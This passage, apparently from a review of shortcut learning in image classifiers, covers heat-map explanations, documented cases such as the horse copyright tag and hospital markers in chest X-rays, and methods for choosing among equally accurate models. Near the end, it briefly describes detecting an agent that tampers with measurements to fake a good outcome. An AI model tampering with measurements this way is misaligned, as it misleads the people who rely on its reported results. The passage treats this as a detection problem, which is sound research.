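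*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from models that use a shortcut with those from models that don't. This is closer to comparing two accurate classifiers than to judging one model alone. A difference between two classifiers' maps can point to a region that nobody suspected. But if both models use the shortcut, their maps may agree and the shortcut could go unnoticed.

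An example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is more favourable to Grad-CAM. A network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". On pictures with the square, the Grad-CAM map peaked on the square every time, compared with 96% for a map of input gradients. On pictures without it, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for gradients. Someone who repeatedly saw the same empty corner highlighted might well become suspicious. But the shortcut was simple and in a fixed position, and the book warns that such tools help only if the user knows to check.

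People can also misread the maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a 2024 systematic review, concludes that heat maps are valuable for detecting biased models but identifies two risks. In some cases, participants who saw heat maps could not tell whether a model had used the image or its caption. In another study, experts who had found an apparent problem in a few examples stopped looking for others.

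An uninformative map may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, including one on a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, in which some participants saw maps of visually striking areas unrelated to the classifier. These maps made participants worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than no explanation did.

Even a map that shows the problem may not change people's decisions. Michigan Engineering reports on a study in which help from deliberately biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. In one case, the model highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

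## Hidden assumptions that heat maps have exposed

In several documented cases, heat maps helped researchers discover that a classifier had not learned what its makers assumed. People who train a horse classifier usually take the label "horse" to mean the animal, but training favours any cue that predicts the label. A classifier may respond to the object, its usual setting, a mark left by whoever produced the picture, or a person's group, such as their gender.

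Researchers compared two accurate models in only some of these cases. In others, they inspected one model and judged its maps against their knowledge of the task. In several cases they used attribution methods other than Grad-CAM, and they made one discovery without a heat map.

### Horses, boats and a copyright tag

The clearest comparison predates Grad-CAM. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compares a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises how small patches of a picture differ from a set of typical patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The paper tests both models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs covering 20 classes of object, and computes the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain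 an object above those that don't.

| Class | Fisher vector score | Network score | Fisher vector map | Network map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag | Horse |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat | Boat |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool, and some grass | Outline of the sheep |

The Fisher vector model and the neural network were almost equally good at recognising horses. But on a typical horse picture, nearly all the heat in the Fisher vector map was on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The model's average map over a random sample of horse pictures also highlighted that corner. Removing the tag completely changed the Fisher vector model's map and weakened its prediction, while the network's map and prediction barely changed.

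Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, also pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The rest had none, so the classifier must also have used other cues to reach its score.

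For boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the setting. Bach and colleagues predict that it would do much worse on boats out of the water, although they did not test this. They also measured the use of context across all 20 classes, using the boxes that the dataset provides around objects:

ratio = (average heat per pixel outside the box) / (average heat per pixel inside the box)

If the average heat per pixel is 0.2 outside the box and 0.4 inside it, the ratio is 0.5. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear against water or sky. A high ratio does not show whether the heat falls on the setting or on a copyright tag, because both lie outside the box.

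Bach and colleagues argue that the network focuses on objects because its higher overall accuracy removes the need for context. They also argue that its deep, multi-task design favours combinations of natural image features over simpler cues such as copyright text. Their experiment can't establish either cause, because the network also benefited from pre-training and from fine-tuning on a later edition of PASCAL VOC.

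### The network's own shortcut

The network also relied on a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues found with a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It has three steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture of a class.
2. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities. A large gap between eigenvalues suggests that the maps fall into distinct groups.
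3. Inspect pictures and maps from each group.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

The network's aeroplane maps also formed distinct groups, one of which highlighted the borders of the picture. The network accepted only square inputs, so the software padded the edges of non-square pictures. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier examined maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing that the network relied on the padding. The network had looked like the sound model in the horse comparison, but that comparison did not test what it used to recognise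 aeroplanes.

### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

Medical images often contain traces of where and how they were taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

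The high figure came partly from combining the hospitals' data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When each hospital's X-rays were scored separately, the network's AUCs were only 0.805 and 0.733.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its heat maps, computed with a version of CAM, highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. These maps show that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

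To test that, Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia networks on five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the two sources.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
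| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better on familiar sources and tended to do worse on the Indiana collection. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is still good evidence that the networks used hospital cues. It supports a stronger conclusion than the heat maps alone.

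### Chest drains

For pneumothorax, a radiologist exposed the assumption without heat maps, by reviewing a classifier's mistakes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH X-rays. The radiologist noticed that many of the cases the model had missed had no chest drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present.

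The network had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The overall figure hid this gap because 80% of the cases had a drain.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on the drain, because treated cases might also be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence, since its models were more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients without the condition. This pattern held across two datasets and both sexes.

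The problem remains a test case for new methods. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases have a drain, with the reverse pattern among other patients, and test data in which all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain status are equally common. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes newer models that combine images with text and fail on particular diagnoses despite good average accuracy.

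### COVID-19 and cues outside the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Many had trained their networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with DenseNet-121. One of their datasets combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The other came from hospitals in one region of Spain.

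Networks trained on the two datasets had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out pictures from their own dataset. DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.70, respectively, on the other dataset. Simpler models showed a similar drop.

DeGrave and colleagues computed heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference pictures instead of using one blank picture. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not normally use to assess COVID-19.

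DeGrave and colleagues then altered the highlighted regions. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers of the positive and negative images. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image, it fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%, so the network must have had other evidence for that prediction. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's probability as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's probability more.

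Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in positive pictures, also raised the probability of a positive answer from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Almost none of the random patches raised it as much, but the network would still have classified the picture as negative.

Grad-CAM can miss small marks. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps of the Xception network consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations.

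### Doctors, nurses and gender

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a classifier that partly used a person's gender to predict a profession. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It mislabelled several female doctors and male nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures in each class the same as before, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set.

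In one example, both networks correctly identified a nurse, but the heat map highlighted the face for the original network and the short sleeves for the retrained one. In another, the original network mistook a doctor for a nurse from the face and hair, while the retrained network recognised the doctor from the white coat and stethoscope.

The original network probably did not use gender alone. Labelling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for about 86% of the search results, the average of 78% and 93%, but for only half of a fully balanced test set. The improvement after rebalancing supports the explanation drawn from the maps. Changing only the hair or face in the test pictures would have tested it more directly.

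The OSCAR experiments of 2025 on face photographs are a similar case, in which classifiers used gender cues to predict hair colour.

### What a second model added

In most of these cases, researchers used the second model to test whether a cue was necessary, or whether changing the training data would change the evidence the classifier used. It was not an equally accurate alternative to the first model.

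| Case | What the label partly came to mean | Second model | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | A mark left by the photograph's source | Network with almost the same score | Showed that the tag was not needed for this accuracy |
| Boats | The object's setting | Network with a score 6 points higher | Showed that a model could use the boat instead |
| Pneumonia | The hospital that took the X-ray | Networks trained with other disease rates | Linked the use of hospital cues to the training data |
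| Pneumothorax | Earlier treatment | None | – |
| COVID-19 | The source of the picture | Networks trained on another dataset, and simpler models | Showed that the problem was not confined to one dataset or design |
| Doctors and nurses | The person's gender | Same design, retrained on balanced data | Showed that new data changed both the maps and the accuracy |

Without a second model for comparison, researchers need another way to recognise suspicious evidence. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, knew which parts of an X-ray matter for diagnosing COVID-19. The horse comparison required less expertise, because seeing two very different maps for the same correct answer was enough reason to look closer.

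Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could use such differences to choose the better model. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007. VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.1%, compared with 69.2% for AlexNet. The test used only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly, so workers couldn't judge the networks by their answers. For each picture, 54 online workers saw a map from each network and rated which seemed more reliable, from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable).

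The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so people favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network, without seeing any difference between the networks' answers. But the maps may not have revealed much about the evidence VGG-16 used. Guided backpropagation can produce almost the same map after a network's weights are randomised, yet VGG-16 kept most of its advantage when workers saw those maps. They may have preferred VGG-16's maps partly because they looked clearer. The networks also differed by about 10 points in accuracy, so the study does not show that people could choose between equally accurate models.

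The maps were not easy to read either. In a related test, 43 workers saw a map for one of the two objects in a picture and had to name that object. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation.

### Cues spread over the whole picture

A heat map assigns credit to places in a picture, but some cues aren't tied to any one place. Suppose a classifier's score for "outdoors" is the total brightness of the picture. A photograph with a bright sky might have brightness values of [[4,4],[1,1]] on a 2×2 grid. The Grad-CAM map would have the same values, with 80% of the credit in the sky. After rescaling from 0 to 1, the map would be [[1,1],[0,0]], and the ground would seem irrelevant even though its brightness counts toward the score.

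The classifier treats every part of the picture equally. Brightening any cell by 1 raises the score by 1, and turning the picture upside down doesn't change it. Covering the sky would lower the score sharply and would seem to confirm the map, but changing the brightness of other regions by the same amount would reveal the error. An often-told story about a tank classifier that had learned to recognize the weather instead involves a similar cue.

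Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells in its final grid were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty, and no X-ray in a sample of 100 had fewer than 21 such cells. The metal tokens were the most visible cue, but differences in scanning, processing or image compression could also leave traces almost everywhere. Some cells may also have received information from a token elsewhere in the image, so the count may overstate how widely the original cues were spread.

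Zech and colleagues found an even simpler whole-picture cue within Mount Sinai. A network could tell emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its pictures with inverted colours, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the pictures themselves.

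Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, look for such cues without using locations. They apply a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, where low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies to fine detail. They average the strength of the waves at each frequency to get a profile of the whole picture, then group pictures with similarly shaped profiles.

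A DenseNet-121 was trained on one collection of chest X-rays and tested on four. Its AUC varied more between groups of images with different frequency profiles than between random groups of the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. ResNet and EfficientNet showed the same pattern. A comparison of highlighted regions could miss this pattern in the networks' errors. The result does not prove that the networks used the frequency profile to make a diagnosis, since images with unusual profiles may be harder to classify.

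Stable maps don't rule out a diffuse cue. The VGG networks that predicted authenticity had stable maps, yet they relied on image quality. Diffuse cues may also explain OSCAR's less clear results on chest X-rays.

### The same place, different properties

Two models may highlight the same object but respond to different properties of it. In the sheep pictures, Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier used the texture of the wool while the network used the animal's outline. Their pixel-level maps showed the difference because one highlighted the inside of the sheep and the other its edge. On a coarse Grad-CAM grid, the inside and the edge could fall in the same cells.

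The ratio of heat outside the object's box to heat inside it also did not capture this distinction. The Fisher vector classifier used wool to identify sheep and largely ignored the animal's shape. Because the wool is inside the box, the ratio was low, which might suggest that the classifier had learned to recognise the animal.

Medical researchers sometimes assume that a classifier is using signs of disease if its heat map highlights a plausible location. *FLIFuse* presents a network that distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia. In its examples, the Grad-CAM maps are concentrated in one area of the lung for bacterial pneumonia and more spread out for viral pneumonia. It concludes that these regions match the usual appearance of each disease well. This match makes it less likely that the network relies on a marker in the corner of the image, but it could still be using contrast or sharpness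 within the lungs. To test this, an investigator could change those properties without changing the shape or position of the affected area.

### Identifying the property with concepts

Concept-based methods are meant to identify what a model responds to, as well as where it is in the image. A concept is a property that people can recognise, such as stripes, wool or a chest drain. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues describe several of these methods and propose a new one.

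TCAV, the concept method that people used to judge dog-breed classifiers in the previous section, works in four steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures.
2. Record the activations that both sets produce at one layer of the network.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector, v.
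4. For each picture of a class, calculate how the class score changes when the activations move in that direction.

The result of the last step is

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity.

Suppose a cell covering a sheep has an activation of 3 in a channel for wool and 3 in a channel for outlines. Model E multiplies the wool channel by 1 and the outline channel by 0, and model F does the reverse. Both Grad-CAM maps therefore have the same value, 3, in that cell. If the concept vector for wool is [1, 0], model E's sensitivity to wool is 1 and model F's is 0. Real networks rarely keep each concept in one channel, so TCAV has to learn the concept's direction from examples.

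An investigator comparing two separately trained networks can use the same example pictures for both but must learn a new vector for each, because the networks' channels don't correspond. The choice of examples also matters, because if all the pictures of chest drains came from one hospital, the vector might represent the hospital as well as the drain.

Visual-TCAV helps detect such mistakes. It multiplies each feature map by the matching entry of the concept vector and adds up the results to produce a map of where the network detects the concept. If a map for "chest drain" highlights the text in the corner, the vector probably represents something else. Visual-TCAV also uses integrated gradients to estimate how much the concept contributed to a particular prediction.

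### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV and Visual-TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. Other methods cut pictures into patches and look for properties that recur in the network's activations. ACE (automated concept-based explanation) divides each picture into segments and groups those with similar activations. ICE (invertible concept-based explanation) uses segments too, but replaces the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation:

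A ≈ W Hᵀ

Each row of A contains one patch's activations, averaged over its area. Each column of H is a concept's direction, and W records how strongly each patch shows each concept. The method presents a concept by displaying the patches with the highest values for it.

Irregular segments must be padded into rectangles, and the padding can affect the network. CRAFT avoids this by cropping random squares, but a square may cut an object in half or contain nothing relevant. Bianchi and colleagues instead use the network's feature maps to decide where to crop, then apply the same factorisation. They discard concepts whose patches are too dissimilar and can merge concepts that are nearly the same.

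They tested the method on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, using 500 ImageNet pictures for each class, and obtained 4 to 12 concepts per class. In a user study, people found these concepts easier to understand and more coherent than those from the other methods. However, tests that removed the concepts from pictures showed that they were only about as faithful to the network's behaviour as the alternatives.

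Cropping still isolates cues that occupy a region, such as separating wool from an outline, more easily than it identifies properties of the whole picture, such as its brightness or frequency profile. Automatic methods also produce a different list of concepts for each network, so someone must match the concepts before comparing two models.

A list of plausible concepts can also be uninformative. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested this with tissue-slide classifiers on seven tasks for which pathologists had described the features that should matter. Dense attribution to a general bank of tissue concepts recovered these features no better than a random baseline, but sparse attribution, which uses only a few concepts at a time, recovered many of them.

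DeGrave and colleagues took another approach, training generative networks to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a genuine sign of disease, but they often changed markers and borders too. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the altered X-rays. This method shows what changed as well as where, but because several properties changed together, an investigator would still have to alter them one at a time to measure the effect of each.

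## Choosing among models that fit equally well

Heat maps and tests on altered pictures can show that one classifier uses the cow and another uses the grass, but not which classifier to keep, because that depends on what the user wants the label "cow" to mean. If every picture labelled "cow" has a green background and no other picture does, the labels would be the same whether "cow" meant the animal or the background.

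More data from the same source would not help, and neither would always choosing the simpler model. That rule would favour the digit over the photograph in the composites, whatever the label stood for. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, validation on data like the training data is not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) note in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rose together, but in others the two were unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

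The choice therefore requires information from outside the training data. This could be a few labelled pictures from a different setting, pairs of pictures that differ only in the relevant property, or an expert's judgement of the heat maps. Many other methods for handling new settings need extra information during training, such as a record of where each picture came from. Teney and colleagues note that an investigator who already has several different models needs extra information only once, to choose between them.

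### Choosing by heat map

Lee and colleagues used the same Grad-CAM maps to distinguish the digit head from the photograph head and to choose between them. They could choose because they had already decided that the photograph was the intended cue. Maps for six more random pictures separated the heads just as clearly. The method needs no new labelled pictures, but someone must know which region should matter.

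If the dataset includes object outlines, software could make the same choice by keeping the model with the largest share of heat inside them. Lee and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. But the wrong cue may also lie inside the outline, so the classifier that recognised sheep by their wool would have done well on this test. Automatic concept discovery is not a complete safeguard either, because, as Adebayo and colleagues note, a method that divides pictures into segments could find a text tag but would miss a blurred background. The safer check is to change the suspected property while leaving the object in place.

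Outlines can also mislead an investigator who uses them to choose the attribution method. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often call an image explanation good if it highlights the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it. An investigator who chose the method whose maps best cover the cow would favour one that highlights the cow for both models, which would hide the difference between them.

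Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a test of explanations that doesn't require a known correct explanation. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the examples most similar in those features, and uses the model's answers for them to predict its answer for the original example. An explanation scores well if these predictions are usually right. In their experiments, AXE detected every case in which someone had altered a model to hide its use of a protected attribute, such as race.

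Those experiments used tabular data. AXE would not work well on the original composites, because either half of the picture predicts both models' answers. It could distinguish the explanations only on a set of images in which the digit and the photograph vary independently.

### Labelling disagreement images

A second option is to label a few pictures on which the models disagree. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by

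distance = Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|

where f_i(x) is head i's prediction for picture x and the sum covers all pairs of heads. The table gives invented probabilities of "cow" from two heads.

| Picture | Animal head | Background head | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cow half hidden by a fence | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Camel on grass | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A person labels the pictures with the largest distances, and the investigator keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Labelling the camel on grass helps choose between the heads because only one can be right, whereas labelling the cow on grass doesn't help because both are right.

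Lee and colleagues needed only one label to find the better head on the composites of digits and photographs. Choosing pictures at random also worked with 32 labels. Random pictures are less efficient because the heads agree on many of them, but people can label them before the models exist.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that train on the extra labels, using versions of Waterbirds and the CelebA faces in which the shortcut was always right. One method added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other retrained only the network's final layer on them. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128, but it also had the advantage of using unlabelled pictures to train its heads.

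For randomly chosen pictures, Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels are enough to guarantee a good choice:

m = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

Here N is the number of heads, δ is the acceptable chance of choosing the wrong one, and Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and a 5% chance of choosing wrongly, the formula gives 36 labels. Increasing the number of heads to 64 raises this only to 63, but keeping two heads and reducing the gap to 10 points raises it to 877. These are worst-case figures, and a wrong choice matters less when the gap is small.

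Relying on a single label is risky with natural photographs, because the picture with the largest distance may be unusual or hard to label. If the better of two heads is right on 90% of the images where they disagree, labeling one of those images at random would identify the better head 90% of the time, and taking the majority result from three would identify it 97% of the time.

For a large collection of downloaded models, Kay and colleagues developed a more elaborate method called CODA. It has four steps:

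1. Add up the models' probabilities for each picture, and treat the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
2. Compare each model with these labels to estimate how often it confuses one class with another.
3. Find the picture whose true label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which model is best by the most.
4. Ask a person for that label, update the estimates, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

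Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks involving images or text. More than half of the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and more than 80% of the time it needed fewer than 100. But CODA starts from the models' consensus, which could be a disadvantage when most of them share a shortcut. If nine out of ten models rely on grass to identify cows, the provisional label for a camel on grass will be "cow", and the one model that recognises the camel will start with a poor rating. True labels can correct this, but CODA may need more of them.

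### Showing people what the models disagree about

Disagreement images can also help people who don't yet know what the competing cues are. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of Aligned AI demonstrated this by recreating the story of the tank classifier that had learned to recognise the weather. They fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly, but on unlabelled pictures with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, it often classified forests without tanks as tanks.

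The company's software then used the unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier that also fitted the training labels. Leask and colleagues displayed the two pictures on which the classifiers differed most, one that only the first classified as a tank and one that only the second did. These two pictures were enough to show that the second classifier was the right one. A heat map would have been less useful, because brightness has no particular location.

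The demonstration is weak evidence for the method, since Leask and colleagues published no algorithm or accuracy figures with it. When a reader asked for technical details, the reply promised a paper. The company calls its approach concept extrapolation, which Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it to another. Fortune (2023) reported that a patent was pending for the company's algorithm, ACE. (It is unrelated to the concept-finding method with the same initials.)

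A full description appeared two years later. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train several heads to fit the labelled pictures and to disagree on only some of the unlabelled ones. With two heads, each training step works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled picture, multiply the first head's probability of A by the second head's probability of B. This estimates how likely the heads are to disagree in that direction. Do the same for the opposite direction.
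2. Select the pictures with the highest values in each direction.
3. Train the heads to disagree more confidently on those pictures, and apply no such pressure to the rest.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures on which the cues conflict. The user supplies a minimum mix rate, which determines how many pictures ACE selects. With 1,000 pictures and a minimum of 10%, split evenly, ACE selects 50 pictures in each direction. DivDis and D-BAT each work best at one particular mix rate, whereas ACE only requires that the true rate be no lower than the minimum, though it works better when the two are close.

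Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on the original Waterbirds, where some training pictures break the pattern. With a minimum of 50%, its worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. The lead over DivDis is small, given the standard deviation of about 8 points in DivDis's result. The difference was clearer for the other head, which identified the background correctly in 90.7% of pictures with ACE and 72.9% with DivDis. A head that follows one cue this closely should help a person recognise what the models disagree about.

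One weakness of ACE is that its accuracy depends on the chosen minimum. Its worst-group accuracy fell to 53.9% with a minimum of 10% instead of 50%. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the highest one that does not substantially worsen the loss on held-out pictures. This worked reasonably well, but they used knowledge of the test results to decide how much worsening to allow.

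### Rejecting a piece of evidence

Another approach lets a user reject a cue and receive a different accurate model within seconds. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, which does this for prototype networks. These networks compare parts of a picture with learned examples called prototypes, such as a bird's wing, and add up the weighted similarities to get each class score. Users can look at the prototypes to see whether any match something irrelevant.

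Proto-RSet keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and varies only the weights on the prototypes. Near the best weights, w*, the loss is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep the loss within the tolerance form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on w*. To reject a prototype, the software looks for points in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, it tells the user that removing the prototype would cost too much accuracy.

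For example, suppose a wing prototype and a coloured-square prototype both have a weight of 1. If their weights change by a and b, the loss rises by

0.1a² + 0.18ab + 0.1b²

Setting the square's weight to zero (b = −1) without changing the wing's weight raises the loss by 0.1. If the wing's weight is also raised to 1.9 (a = 0.9), the loss rises by only 0.019. Only the second model is within a tolerance of 0.05. The wing can replace the square because the two prototypes carry overlapping information. Without that overlap, the middle term would be zero, no change to the wing's weight would help, and the software would reject the request.

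Donnelly and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species. They added a coloured square to the training pictures of 100 species, with a different colour for each. They then asked 31 online workers to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The workers removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes in total. The table compares four ways of removing the same prototypes.

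| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Retrain the last layer with a penalty on those weights | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 | +0.8 |

ProtoPDebug improved accuracy on average, but the standard deviation was 10.4 points, so it sometimes lowered accuracy substantially. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy nearly as well as Proto-RSet, but other tests showed that the unwanted prototypes could keep some of their influence.

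In a second test, Donnelly and colleagues examined a network that classified skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes either duplicated another or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software blocked the removal of the tenth, and when Donnelly and colleagues removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

That result does not show that the tenth prototype was medically relevant. The prototype may have matched a cue that, like surgical ink, predicts the label for the wrong reason. A network with different convolutional layers might also have been as accurate without it, since Proto-RSet covers only a small part of the full Rashomon set. If a user rejects so many prototypes that no model is left, the system can add new prototypes from random patches of the training images.

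The main drawback is that the user must start with a prototype network. An investigator who has only ordinary classifiers and their Grad-CAM maps can't make these edits. Once the prototype network was trained, computing the set of alternatives took less than 20 minutes in all 18 combinations of dataset and network that Donnelly and colleagues tried.

### Keeping several models and abstaining

If nobody can tell yet which model to choose, the user can keep several, accept their answer when they agree, and refer the picture to a person when they don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show an animal on the wrong background, and one classifier always goes by the animal while another always goes by the background. The background classifier alone would make 100 errors. Using both would avoid all of them, but a person would have to check those 100 pictures.

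Averaging the models' probabilities, the usual way to combine them, would not resolve the conflict. If one model gives "cow" a 98% probability and the other gives it 2%, the average is 50%. The 50% is a useful warning, and Daniels and colleagues suggest using the whole set of models to estimate uncertainty.

Real networks also disagree for reasons unrelated to competing cues. If a person had to review every ordinary photograph on which two of the ResNet-50 copies with different seeds disagree, they would review about one in six. Referring only the disagreements in which both models are confident would reduce the number but could miss some real conflicts. Abstaining when models disagree does not protect against a shortcut that all the models share, because they will agree on the wrong answer.

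Sometimes a disagreement between two classifiers is enough to determine the answer. Daniels and colleagues describe a task in which a model must judge whether a good outcome really happened or an agent tampered with the measurements to make it look that way. The agent never tampers when the outcome is real. If one classifier has learned to detect good outcomes and the other has learned to detect only good measurements, any disagreement between them means the outcome was not real.

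### When the right model is missing

These methods can choose only among the models that training produced, so Benoit and colleagues consider finding the models more critical than choosing between them. Lee and colleagues partly address this problem. On a simple two-dimensional task, their 20 linear heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the training data. But a flexible network can fit the training data and still label new pictures in almost any way. With two classes and 100 new pictures, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of labels, too many to cover by adding heads.

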